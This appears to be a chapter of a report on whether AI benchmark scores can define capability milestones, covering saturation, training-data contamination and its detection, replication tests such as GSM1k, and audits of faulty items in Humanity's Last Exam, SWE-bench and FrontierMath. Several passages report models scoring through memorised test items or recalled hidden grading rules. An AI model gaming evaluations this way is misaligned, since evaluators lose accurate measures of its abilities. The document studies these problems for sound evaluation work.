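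ARC-AGI-2 gives a cleaner comparison. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025 scored 37.6%, and less than eight months later Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%.

The figure for Humanity's Last Exam is the least current. It is calculated from the error and the 11.4-point spread that Akhtar and colleagues report for the top five systems. They gave the test a saturation index of only 0.22, but their data date from about when the ARC-AGI-2 score was 37.6%, so the index may no longer hold.

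People also mean different things when they call these tests saturated. OpenAI claimed in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" Tier 4 with a score of 98%, meaning that one system scored close to full marks. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated because AI systems had, between them, solved every problem at least once. Neither fact is enough to meet Akhtar and colleagues' definition, which depends on how close the scores of several top systems are. 量子位 reports a score of 83.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, or about six fewer of the 41 private problems than Astra solved. That gap is large enough to distinguish the two models, but the test has almost no room left to show that a future system is better than Astra.

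OpenAI's sense of saturation is the most relevant of the three for defining a milestone, because Epoch AI's pooled count could reach 100% even if no single system solved more than half the problems.

### Ranking and passing

A saturated test is close to useless for ranking the best systems, but a milestone definition only has to establish whether a system has reached a fixed level.

Psychologists make the same distinction between norm-referenced tests, which compare a person's score with other people's, and criterion-referenced tests, which relate the score to what the person can do. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) gives the example of a debugging test on which a score of 38 means that a programmer can open the debugger and nothing more, whether the average programmer scores 42 or 400.

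A leaderboard is norm-referenced, meaning that it judges each AI model against other models. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) calls this reference group very volatile because the field moves so fast. A score that leads the table can be unremarkable a few months later. A milestone with a fixed threshold avoids this problem.

*AILuminate* (2025) describes a benchmark that grades models by how often they give unsafe responses, using both a fixed standard and a relative one. A model earns the grade "Excellent" if no more than 0.1% of its responses are unsafe, and "Very Good" if its rate of unsafe responses is at most half that of a reference. If every new model met the 0.1% limit, the benchmark could no longer rank them, but "Excellent" would still mean what it means today. The meaning of "Very Good" would change whenever the organisers chose a new reference.

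A milestone does need a precise measurement near its threshold, which a small test may not provide. Suppose the threshold were 90% on Tier 4's 41 private problems, so a system had to solve 37. A system that could solve 85% of such problems in the long run would pass about one time in four by luck. On a test of 1,000 similar problems, it would almost never pass. More items therefore help a milestone as well as a leaderboard, but the milestone needs items that separate systems just below the threshold from those just above it. It doesn't matter if every leading system is well above the threshold.

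Saturation alone is not a reason to drop a benchmark from a milestone definition. Akhtar and colleagues accept that scores bunching near the ceiling of a valid test can mean that systems have mastered the task. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of AI evaluation, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) likewise conclude that saturation does not prove a benchmark invalid, though it makes small score differences harder to interpret. If 90% on MMLU was a sensible mark for broad academic knowledge in 2021, it did not become a worse one because many systems now exceed it.

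This defence fails if the scores are high for a reason other than mastery, such as training on the test items, or if faulty items keep a competent system below the threshold. Akhtar and Reuel call saturation on a test with known validity problems the "worst case", because people will believe the question of capability is settled.

A valid test can also measure less than the milestone requires. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes Epoch AI's next mathematics benchmark, which consists of 68 significant problems that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can verify. Astra solved two that no mathematician had solved, but the 66 it did not solve show how much mathematics lies beyond a near-perfect score on Tier 4. Tier 4 could still mark a milestone such as "solves research-level problems that have a short, checkable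 answer", but not "does the work of a research mathematician", no matter how many systems scored 100%.

High average scores can also hide important differences between systems. Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that two systems that score 99% on the same test may not have the same capabilities if the test does not distinguish well between strong performers. A ceiling score in one field is weak evidence of ability in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra holds the record in mathematics on Epoch AI's capabilities index but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

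The usual remedies for saturation can make a benchmark worse at defining a milestone. Tests designed to rank people leave out questions that everyone answers correctly. *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014) identifies this as a gap when the test-taker is a machine, because a machine may lack the basic knowledge that the examiners took for granted. Benchmark designers create a similar gap when they replace easy items with harder ones to spread out the leading systems again. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular refreshes and harder examples. This is good advice for a leaderboard, but if a milestone requires 90% on a named benchmark, each refresh changes what a system must do to reach it. Anyone who defines a milestone by a benchmark score therefore has a reason to keep using the old items after leaderboards have dropped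 them, as long as systems have not learned the answers in training.

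## Contamination: when the test has entered the training

Published benchmarks are part of the public web, and developers train language models on a large share of it. Anyone still using an old test for a milestone therefore has to ask whether a system worked out the answers or had already seen them. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a multilingual benchmark, points out that evaluators can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but cannot undo it.

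It is hard to say in general how much a leak raises a score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes small models trained on web text mixed with copies of a mathematics test. A single copy improved their performance beyond what the usual scaling formula predicts for any amount of clean training, and further training on fresh text reduced the effect. But *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which a single copy barely changed the score. The largest model in the 2026 experiments had 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown.

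### How a test reaches a model

The simplest form of contamination is a word-for-word copy of the test in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four open base models, which have been trained on text but not yet tuned into assistants. The experimenters gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with their answers. In one programming problem it reproduced a misspelling, "examble". It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K.

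Many developers search their training data for long runs of words that also occur in a benchmark and delete the matches, but this misses questions that have been reworded or translated. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) deliberately creates this kind of contamination by rewording GSM8K questions without changing the numbers or answers, then training models on half of them. A model trained this way can learn the answers without seeing the original wording.

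In tests of programming and computer use, solutions and grading scripts can leak from code repositories, as can the questions. One task in Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden grading script checks that each voice stays within a certain range, but the instructions do not mention ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the model Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges when asked to list its instructions. This is weaker evidence of a leak than it seems, because any harmony textbook gives conventional ranges for the four voices. A comparison with the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, is more convincing. While solving 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on nine and K3 on one, although these counts come from an automatic judge.

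Evaluators can also leak a test by running it. To test a commercial model, they usually have to send every question to the company's servers, where the company may log it. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with a school exam, where each candidate can remember and pass on only a few of the questions.

A developer can also raise a score without any leak, by training the model on many similar exercises or tuning it to the expected answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases where the test items themselves enter the training data. If the milestone is "can do school arithmetic", a model that has learned to do it by practising a million problems has reached the milestone. But if the test is supposed to stand for some wider ability, such practice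 makes the score a worse guide to that ability.

### Checking the order of the questions

Outsiders can rarely search a company's training data, but Oren and colleagues found a way to test for a leak using only the probabilities that a model assigns to text. The test relies on a benchmark's questions usually appearing online in one fixed order, which is usually arbitrary.

Suppose a test has four questions, published in a random order out of 24 possible ones. A model that was never trained on the file would assign the highest probability to the published order only about 4% of the time. Training on the file tends to make the model assign that order a higher probability than the others, because question 2 follows question 1 in the training text.

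A real test has too many possible orders to try them all, so the evaluator compares the published order with *m* random shuffles. If the model assigns a higher probability to *k* of the shuffles than to the published order, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme without a leak) is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1). With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A much smaller one would require many more shuffles, and the model has to process the whole test for each.

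Oren and colleagues therefore prefer a version that cuts the test into blocks:

1. Divide the published list into, say, 50 blocks of consecutive questions.
2. For each block, compute the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the published order, and the average of the same quantity over several shuffles of the block.
3. Subtract the second number from the first. If the published order scores −812 and the shuffles average −815, the difference is 3.
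4. Use a t-test to check whether the average difference across all the blocks is above zero.

One positive difference means very little, but if nearly all of the 50 blocks come out positive, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

Oren and colleagues tested the method by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text in which they had planted ten test sets, each between one and a hundred times. The method found every set planted ten or more times and missed all three planted once. In further trials, detection became reliable at about four copies. They then checked several open models of the time, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, for eight public benchmarks and found little sign of widespread verbatim contamination.

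*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the method to multilingual tests and, using a strict p-value cut-off of 0.001, flagged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. At least one of the flagged tests, XQuAD, groups its questions by the passage they refer to, and a model might assign that grouping a higher probability without having been trained on the test. But Gemma's base model was not flagged, which suggests that grouping is not the whole explanation.

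The method also can't detect paraphrases or leaked solutions, and it would miss a test whose questions the developer had shuffled before training. It requires the model's probabilities, which a company need not disclose. Even a clear positive result shows only that the file was in the training data. Judging whether a model has reached a milestone also requires knowing how much the file raised its score.

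### Writing the test a second time

Researchers can measure the effect on the score by writing a new test as similar as possible to the old one and checking whether systems do worse on it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) did this for two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers had been competing on both for almost ten years. They were not supposed to train on the test images, but they kept whichever changes to their models raised the test score, which can gradually fit a model to those particular images.

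Recht and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original sources and the original instructions for choosing and labelling images. Models scored 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images than on the original test set, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. By one measure, the ImageNet drop equalled about five years of progress.

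The rankings hardly changed. ImageNet's top model came third on the new images, and AlexNet, from 2012, was 64th on both tests. If researchers had been overfitting to the old test, the latest models should have lost the most, because they had been through the most rounds of selection. Instead, the better models tended to lose slightly less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, and they checked this by building three versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs. They knew what share of human annotators had agreed that each photograph showed the object in question.

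| How they chose the images | Average agreement among annotators | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match agreement on the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from images with at least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images with the highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of photographs moved the average score by 14 points, even though all the labels were correct in all three versions. This matters more for a milestone than for a leaderboard, because the rankings barely changed. If someone had set a threshold of 80% on ImageNet, the best model would have passed with 82.9% on the old test and failed with 72.2% on the new one, without any cheating.

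The first version was supposed to match the original test's difficulty, and *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why it didn't. The paper compares the matching process to trying to match a pile of rigged coins that always land heads by flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but only about half will land heads on the next flip. Similarly, ten annotators will sometimes all agree on a rather unclear photograph by luck, so a search for photographs with high agreement will include some unclear ones. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 annotators, agreement was 85% for the old images and 81% for the new. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

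A drop on a replacement test doesn't prove that the old score was inflated, because the new test may be harder. Whoever builds the replacement has to show that it is equally difficult, preferably with measurements that weren't used to choose its items.

### Arithmetic problems, old and new

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, a replacement for GSM8K. Scale AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations, paid people to write new problems without help from language models, at a total cost of about $180,000. For each problem, the writer saw three examples from GSM8K and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after independent solving, quality checks and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers.

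Zhang and colleagues then compared the two tests' difficulty in other ways:

- They showed people four old problems and one new one, and offered a reward for spotting the new one. People were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- They gave 14 people fifteen minutes on each test. On average the solvers finished 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones.
- They tested two models whose training data was older than GSM8K, and found little difference between the scores.

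These checks are good but not conclusive. With only 14 solvers, the timed comparison would probably have missed a modest difference in difficulty. *Excess Separability* (2026) objects that a gap between the tests could still come from imperfect matching or some unmeasured source of difficulty, and proposes also checking whether the two sets can be told apart by superficial features alone.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Unlike on ImageNet, the losses depended heavily on the model. The Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size, while GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. A difference in difficulty alone would hardly explain this pattern, though the strongest models might have been capable enough that slightly harder problems did not lower their scores.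 A ranking based on GSM8K could also mislead, since two models with the same score could be as much as 8 points apart on new problems. Several obscure models near the top of a popular leaderboard did substantially worse on GSM1k.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops in score, which suggests partial memorisation. But the relationship was modest and had exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops without assigning the text a very high probability, perhaps because its developers had trained it on similar reasoning steps. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data, but their scores hardly dropped.

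A model whose score dropped could still be able to do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size. Contamination had exaggerated a real ability. Dismissing a system as a memoriser because its benchmark leaked is almost as big a mistake as taking the leaked score at face value.

### The same experiments on current models

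The frontier models tested on GSM1k showed no drop, but they date from 2024, and later models might. MaxxBench, a 2026 benchmark, takes 89 programming tasks from an existing test and slightly changes the requirements or the starting code, for example by demanding lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and stayed ahead. These drops are larger than any on GSM1k, but an additional requirement can make a task harder for anybody, and nobody knows how much harder because programmers haven't attempted both versions. The ImageNet result is a good reason not to attribute the whole drop to overfitting.

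*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also proposes an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every recited item as wrong. Of the four base models, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest ordinary average across 20 benchmarks, 85.2%, and the lowest Anti-Hack average, 68.6%. The two models that recited the least each lost less than 2 points.

The Anti-Hack score is effective at exposing leaks but a poor estimate of ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91% to 17%. The published percentages imply that ERNIE solved about 86% of the problems it did not recite, which were a fifth of the total, and 92% of those it did. Some of the unrecited problems may also have been in its training data, so 86% could be too high. Still, the 6-point difference is far smaller than the Anti-Hack score suggests, although the two figures fall on either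 side of a 90% threshold.

### Keeping the questions out of reach

The simplest defence is a canary string, a unique sequence of random characters that a benchmark's creators put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete the files that contain it, and a model that can complete the string was evidently trained on at least one of them. The defence fails if developers don't search, or if somebody copies a question into a forum post without the string. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks by hundreds of researchers, included a canary string, but OpenAI still found that parts of the benchmark had got into GPT-4's training data.

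A held-out set, which the organisers keep from the public and from developers until they run the test, offers stronger protection. According to Truong and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology often keeps the images in its face-recognition tests secret even after an evaluation is over. A test is harder to keep secret when the system runs on its developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to several companies. They believed that companies do not usually train on such queries, but they held back a few problems in case they were wrong. A cautious organiser would treat any item as public once a developer's server has processed it.

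Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a test for faulty questions or a slanted selection. Truong and colleagues recommend hiding the questions and answers but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. This seems right but incomplete, since a published design won't reveal a wrong answer key. It is unclear whether secrecy also delays saturation.

Organisers can also generate new items for every test. The simplest method is to have a program replace the numbers in a fixed template, but a model that has learned the template can still pass without having memorised the answers. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a more ambitious system, FLAME, which generates whole new problems from source material. Its developers hid parts of the problems and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4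 to guess the missing text, which should be hard for a model that has not seen the problem. All three guessed correctly much less often than on existing benchmarks, but apparently still did so sometimes, and the developers suspect that some problems contain patterns that give the answer away. As with the ImageNet replication, each new batch may also be slightly harder or easier than the last.

The surest way to keep an item out of the training data is to write it after training has finished. Truong and colleagues recall an early check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. The samples are small and the recent problems may have been harder, but so large a difference is hard to explain without memorisation. LiveBench routinely draws its questions from recent sources, as Ulurmak and Kurban note. Sarma and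 colleagues recommend monthly refreshes and held-out sets run by organisations outside the frontier laboratories. However, a question written after one model was trained will predate later models, and a question on a new topic may be a close variant of an old one.

Questions about future events further reduce the risk of contamination, because nobody knows the answer when the system gives its own. In February, Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, which puts questions about science, politics, technology and other topics to the main AI models and compares their forecasts with those of the Metaculus community and selected professional forecasters. At the launch, the professionals were still ahead, and Metaculus projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

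Questions about future events offer the best protection against contamination, because there are no answers yet to leak. They are more awkward as a basis for a milestone. Evaluators have to wait for the events, and some batches of events are easier to predict than others, so a fixed threshold would mean something different each time. Comparing the system with people who forecast the same events solves much of this second problem, as long as the same sort of people keep taking part. Another difficulty is that the test measures forecasting, which most milestone definitions do not mention.

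### Passes and failures

Contamination usually raises scores, so it can invalidate a pass on an old test. A system that fails despite contamination probably lacks the ability being tested.

A leak weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a system has an ability or lacks it. A system with the ability passes the test 95% of the time, and one without it passes 5% of the time. After a pass, the evaluator should be 95% confident that the system has the ability. If the test has leaked and a system without the ability passes half the time, the evaluator should be only about 66% confident after a pass (0.95 divided by 0.95 + 0.50). After a failure, the probability that the system has the ability is 5% without the leak and 9% with it.

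Contamination can also lower a score, because a system may repeat a memorised answer after the question has changed. Kimi K3.1 reportedly kept applying a remembered grading rule after researchers had edited the task to contradict it. Faulty questions and a poor harness can also cause failures, whether or not the test has leaked. But if a system scores 40% on a fair, well-run test that has been on the web for five years, its developer can't blame contamination for the low score.

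An old public test is therefore a sensible first screen, because it is cheap to run and a system that fails it can be ruled out with little dispute. A pass needs confirmation on items that the system cannot have seen, with evidence that they are as difficult as the old ones. This confirmation matters more when the score is close to the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a system that scores 99% would still pass after losing the 8 points that the worst models lost on GSM1k, but a system that scores 91% might have passed only because of contamination.

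## How new tests are built and what can be wrong with them

A system that passes an old test has to pass again on new items it cannot have seen. Developers of a new test choose a domain, write candidate items, discard many of them, check the answers, measure how well people do, and decide how much to publish. Mistakes at any of these steps affect the scores, and because the test is new, outsiders have had no time to find them.

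The ARC-AGI series uses puzzles and games that untrained people can solve, while Humanity's Last Exam uses questions that few people could answer outside their own field.

| Test | What an item is | What a candidate item had to survive |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | A few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and a new grid to apply it to | Its author's requirement that every rule be new and need no special knowledge |
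| Humanity's Last Exam (January 2025) | A specialist question with a short answer | Leading models had to get it wrong, then experts reviewed it |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | A grid puzzle that takes more steps of reasoning | At least two people had to solve it |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | A game without instructions | At least two of ten people had to finish it, and random play had to fail |

### Choosing a domain and writing the items

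The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI benchmark to measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill, regardless of what it already knows. Such a test cannot draw on most subjects, because a system trained on the web has read about them. Chollet's grid puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that an object still exists when something covers it. The games in ARC-AGI-3 follow the same rule. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's account of how it built the test, the games' developers could not use letters, numbers, pictures of keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go".

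*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is designed to test the specialist knowledge that ARC-AGI leaves out. Both tests need answers that a computer can mark, so neither can include a negotiation or a lesson for a confused child. A milestone tied to such a test has the same limit.

Test items can also be easier than they look. In the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden tasks without general intelligence, by trying combinations of operations that its author had written by hand. For ARC-AGI-3, the developers therefore had a program press buttons at random for up to a million steps, and rejected a level if random play won more than once in 10,000 tries. They exempted the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial. In one published game, random play wins that level once in 355 tries. This has little effect on the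 game's score, because the first level of a five-level game counts for only a fifteenth of it.

The developers also checked that the games were different enough from one another. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This makes it harder for a system to earn points repeatedly with one trick.

ARC Prize released a preview in the summer of 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. The winning entry scored 12.58% on the hidden games, mostly by learning which actions changed the screen and trying those. A preview can reveal this kind of shortcut while there is still time to change the games.

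### What "humans can solve it" means

ARC Prize tested ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 untrained people. It then dropped from the evaluation sets any task that fewer than two of them had solved (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). For ARC-AGI-3, it invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions, and paid them $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game once. If fewer than two completed every level, ARC Prize returned the game to its developer, who watched recordings to see where people had got stuck. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games, and the finished benchmark has 135.

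ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. That is true of the group, but it does not mean that any one person could. A game qualifies even if eight of its ten players fail to finish it. It can also qualify partly by luck. If only one person in ten could finish a game, the chance that two or more of ten testers would do so is about 26%, and a developer can revise a failed game and try again. Many of the games had six or more people finish them, well above the minimum of two.

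The score compares the number of actions a system needs with a human baseline. For each level, ARC Prize ranks only the people who completed it by how many actions they used, and takes roughly the middle count as the baseline. If the baseline is *h* actions and the system needs *a*, its score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², capped so that a very short solution cannot raise the average too much. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

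When ARC Prize launched the test, it contrasted humans at 100% with AI systems below 1%. The human figure is the share of games that enough people finished, while each AI figure is a squared measure of one system's efficiency. A person who finished every level with a third more actions than the baseline would score only 56% on the AI measure.

The gap was still real. ARC Prize stops a system after five times the typical human number of actions, so any level it completes earns roughly 4% or more. A system with a total score of 0.5% therefore completed at most about an eighth of the levels, counting later levels more heavily. The formula matters more at higher scores. A system that finished every level with 40% more actions than the baseline would score about 51%, which a reader could easily take to mean that it failed half the games.

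If two strangers finish a game during human testing, they also prove that it can be finished. Humanity's Last Exam has no equivalent check, because so few people can answer any given question.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question. The organisers tested each question on several leading models before any human reviewed it. They rejected a short-answer question if any model answered it correctly, but allowed one correct answer on a multiple-choice question because the model might have guessed. About 13,000 questions passed this test, and 2,500 remain in the final version.

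Filtering questions against an existing model is a sensible way to build a hard test, but it biases the first scores. Suppose the organisers start with 1,000 questions and use one model as the filter. It cannot solve 400 of them, and it solves each of the other 600 half the time.

1. On the first run the model gets 300 questions right and 700 wrong.
2. The organisers keep the 700. The model's score on the new test is 0%, because they removed everything it got right.
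3. Of those 700 questions, 300 are ones that the model solves half the time. On a second run it gets about 150 of them right, which is 21%.

The model has gone from 0% to 21% without any improvement. Anyone who plotted the two scores would see rapid progress.

The filter also distorts comparisons between models. A rival that is as good as the first model but has unrelated weaknesses would score 30% on the original 1,000 questions, as the first model did, and about 30% on the 700 that remain. It would then appear nine points better than the first model, only because the organisers used the first model as the filter.

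The effect on Humanity's Last Exam was smaller. The filter models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% when Phan and colleagues ran them on the finished test. A question was accepted only if several models got it wrong, so when one model missed a question through bad luck, another was likely to answer it correctly and rule it out. A few points at the bottom of the scale hardly matter for a milestone with a threshold of 90%, but they matter a great deal for a claim that scores have doubled since launch. Organisers can reduce the problem by giving each model several tries at a question before accepting the question, and by recording scores only from the second run onwards.

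ARC Prize selects against current systems in a different way. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on that year's competition, gives the series' aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The designers look for a weakness when they choose the format, and this can be very effective. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Unlike a score lowered by bad luck, a low score caused by a real weakness will not rise on a second run. But it is little evidence of how the system compares with people on other kinds of tasks.

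### Filters that collect mistakes

If the answer key is wrong on a question, almost any model will be marked wrong on it, including one that solves it correctly. A filter that keeps only the questions models get wrong therefore keeps nearly all the questions with errors in the key.

The numbers from Humanity's Last Exam show how strong this effect can be. Suppose that only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys, and that the models failed all of those. Then 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that got through would be faulty, or about 16%, so filtering alone would have made faults about five times as common. This calculation simplifies by treating every attempt as a separate question.

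Expert reviewers were supposed to catch errors, but the organisers did not expect them to verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes. The limit is understandable given the thousands of questions to review, but a question that belongs in this test probably has a solution that takes longer to check.

*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an early audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature. FutureHouse used one of its agents and outside experts to check the exam's 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions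 that had passed its checks.

In their own check, Phan and colleagues found lower rates. Experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Both audits are believable, because the rate depends on which questions the auditors pick and how much evidence they require to call an answer wrong.

A later audit, *HLE-Verified* by Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba (2026), covered the whole test. The researchers had outside experts judge each question and answer, gave several models eight tries at each question, and left the decision to their own experts. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as released. They repaired another 1,143, after two teams had separately proposed each repair. They published the remaining 689 as uncertain, with a note on the expertise needed to settle them.

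The nearly three-quarters of questions that were marked uncertain or repaired were not necessarily all wrong, since an uncertain question may be good and some repairs were probably small. The change in scores gives a better estimate of how many questions were wrong. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original statement or answer was wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain, they make up about a quarter of the test.

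The revision risks being circular, because language models helped find the faults and suggest the repairs, and Alibaba develops its own models. If the models share a misconception, an answer key revised with their help could move towards it, and all their scores would rise. Zhai and colleagues guarded against this by giving experts the final say.

### Audits of programming tests

SWE-bench, published in 2023, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from twelve open-source Python projects. A model has to change the project's code without seeing the tests used to check the change. The programmers who originally did the work wrote those tests to check their own solution, so the tests may not reliably check other solutions.

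OpenAI knew that this caused problems. In 2024 it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which it released as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a February 2026 audit of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. Together they found serious faults that the 2024 reviewers had missed in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

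In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details that the description doesn't specify. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a programmer who fixes the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for work that isn't in the description. In one of these tasks, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description includes only one.

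The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 kept failing. Across the whole test, the audit found faults in at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%. Nobody examined the other 362 in the same way. Any faults among those more likely helped o3 than hurt it, since o3 was passing them. Auditing only failures reveals errors that lower a score but misses those that raise it, so a fair audit should also include a random sample of passes.

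OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after the audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the test's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and concluded that 249 were broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures could be too low.

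By then the best models were passing 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. A model with that score fails 144 tasks. Even if all of those were broken, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks that the agents found, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers found. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little, so an incomplete fix gets full marks. The engineers thought this was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents put it at 4.1%. The errors therefore both raise and lower the score, so adding a few points can't correct for them.

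### An audit of a mathematics test

Expert vetting did not keep errors out of FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The number rose after people checked them. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, for a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%).

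The rate was nearly the same in the hardest tier (19 of 50 problems) as in the other three (128 of 300), so a few problems too hard to check do not fully explain it.

The errors also change how old scores look, such as the January 2026 record of 15 out of 48 on Tier 4. If errors in the answer key meant that no system could get credit for the problems Epoch AI later changed or removed, only about 30 sound problems were left, and the record-holding system had solved roughly half of them. This is the most extreme case, since some corrections may not have affected the result. Still, a forecaster who relied on the published score could have greatly underestimated the system.

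Better models make faults in a test easier to find. An auditor can have them attempt every item many times, then check the items where the models agree with one another but not with the answer key. Test makers could do the same before releasing a new test.

### What a wrong key does to a threshold

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 120 of them. A system that answers every question correctly scores 88%, so it fails a milestone that requires 90%. A system that scores 90% must have given the same wrong answer as the key on at least 20 questions.

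A model that scores above 88% might have made the same mistakes as the question writers, guessed luckily on multiple choice, or learned the answer key in training. Its points above 88% are evidence of one of these rather than of skill.

OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible to solve honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. To reach a threshold of 90%, a system would then have to pass at least 32 of the faulty tasks, most easily by having seen the solutions.

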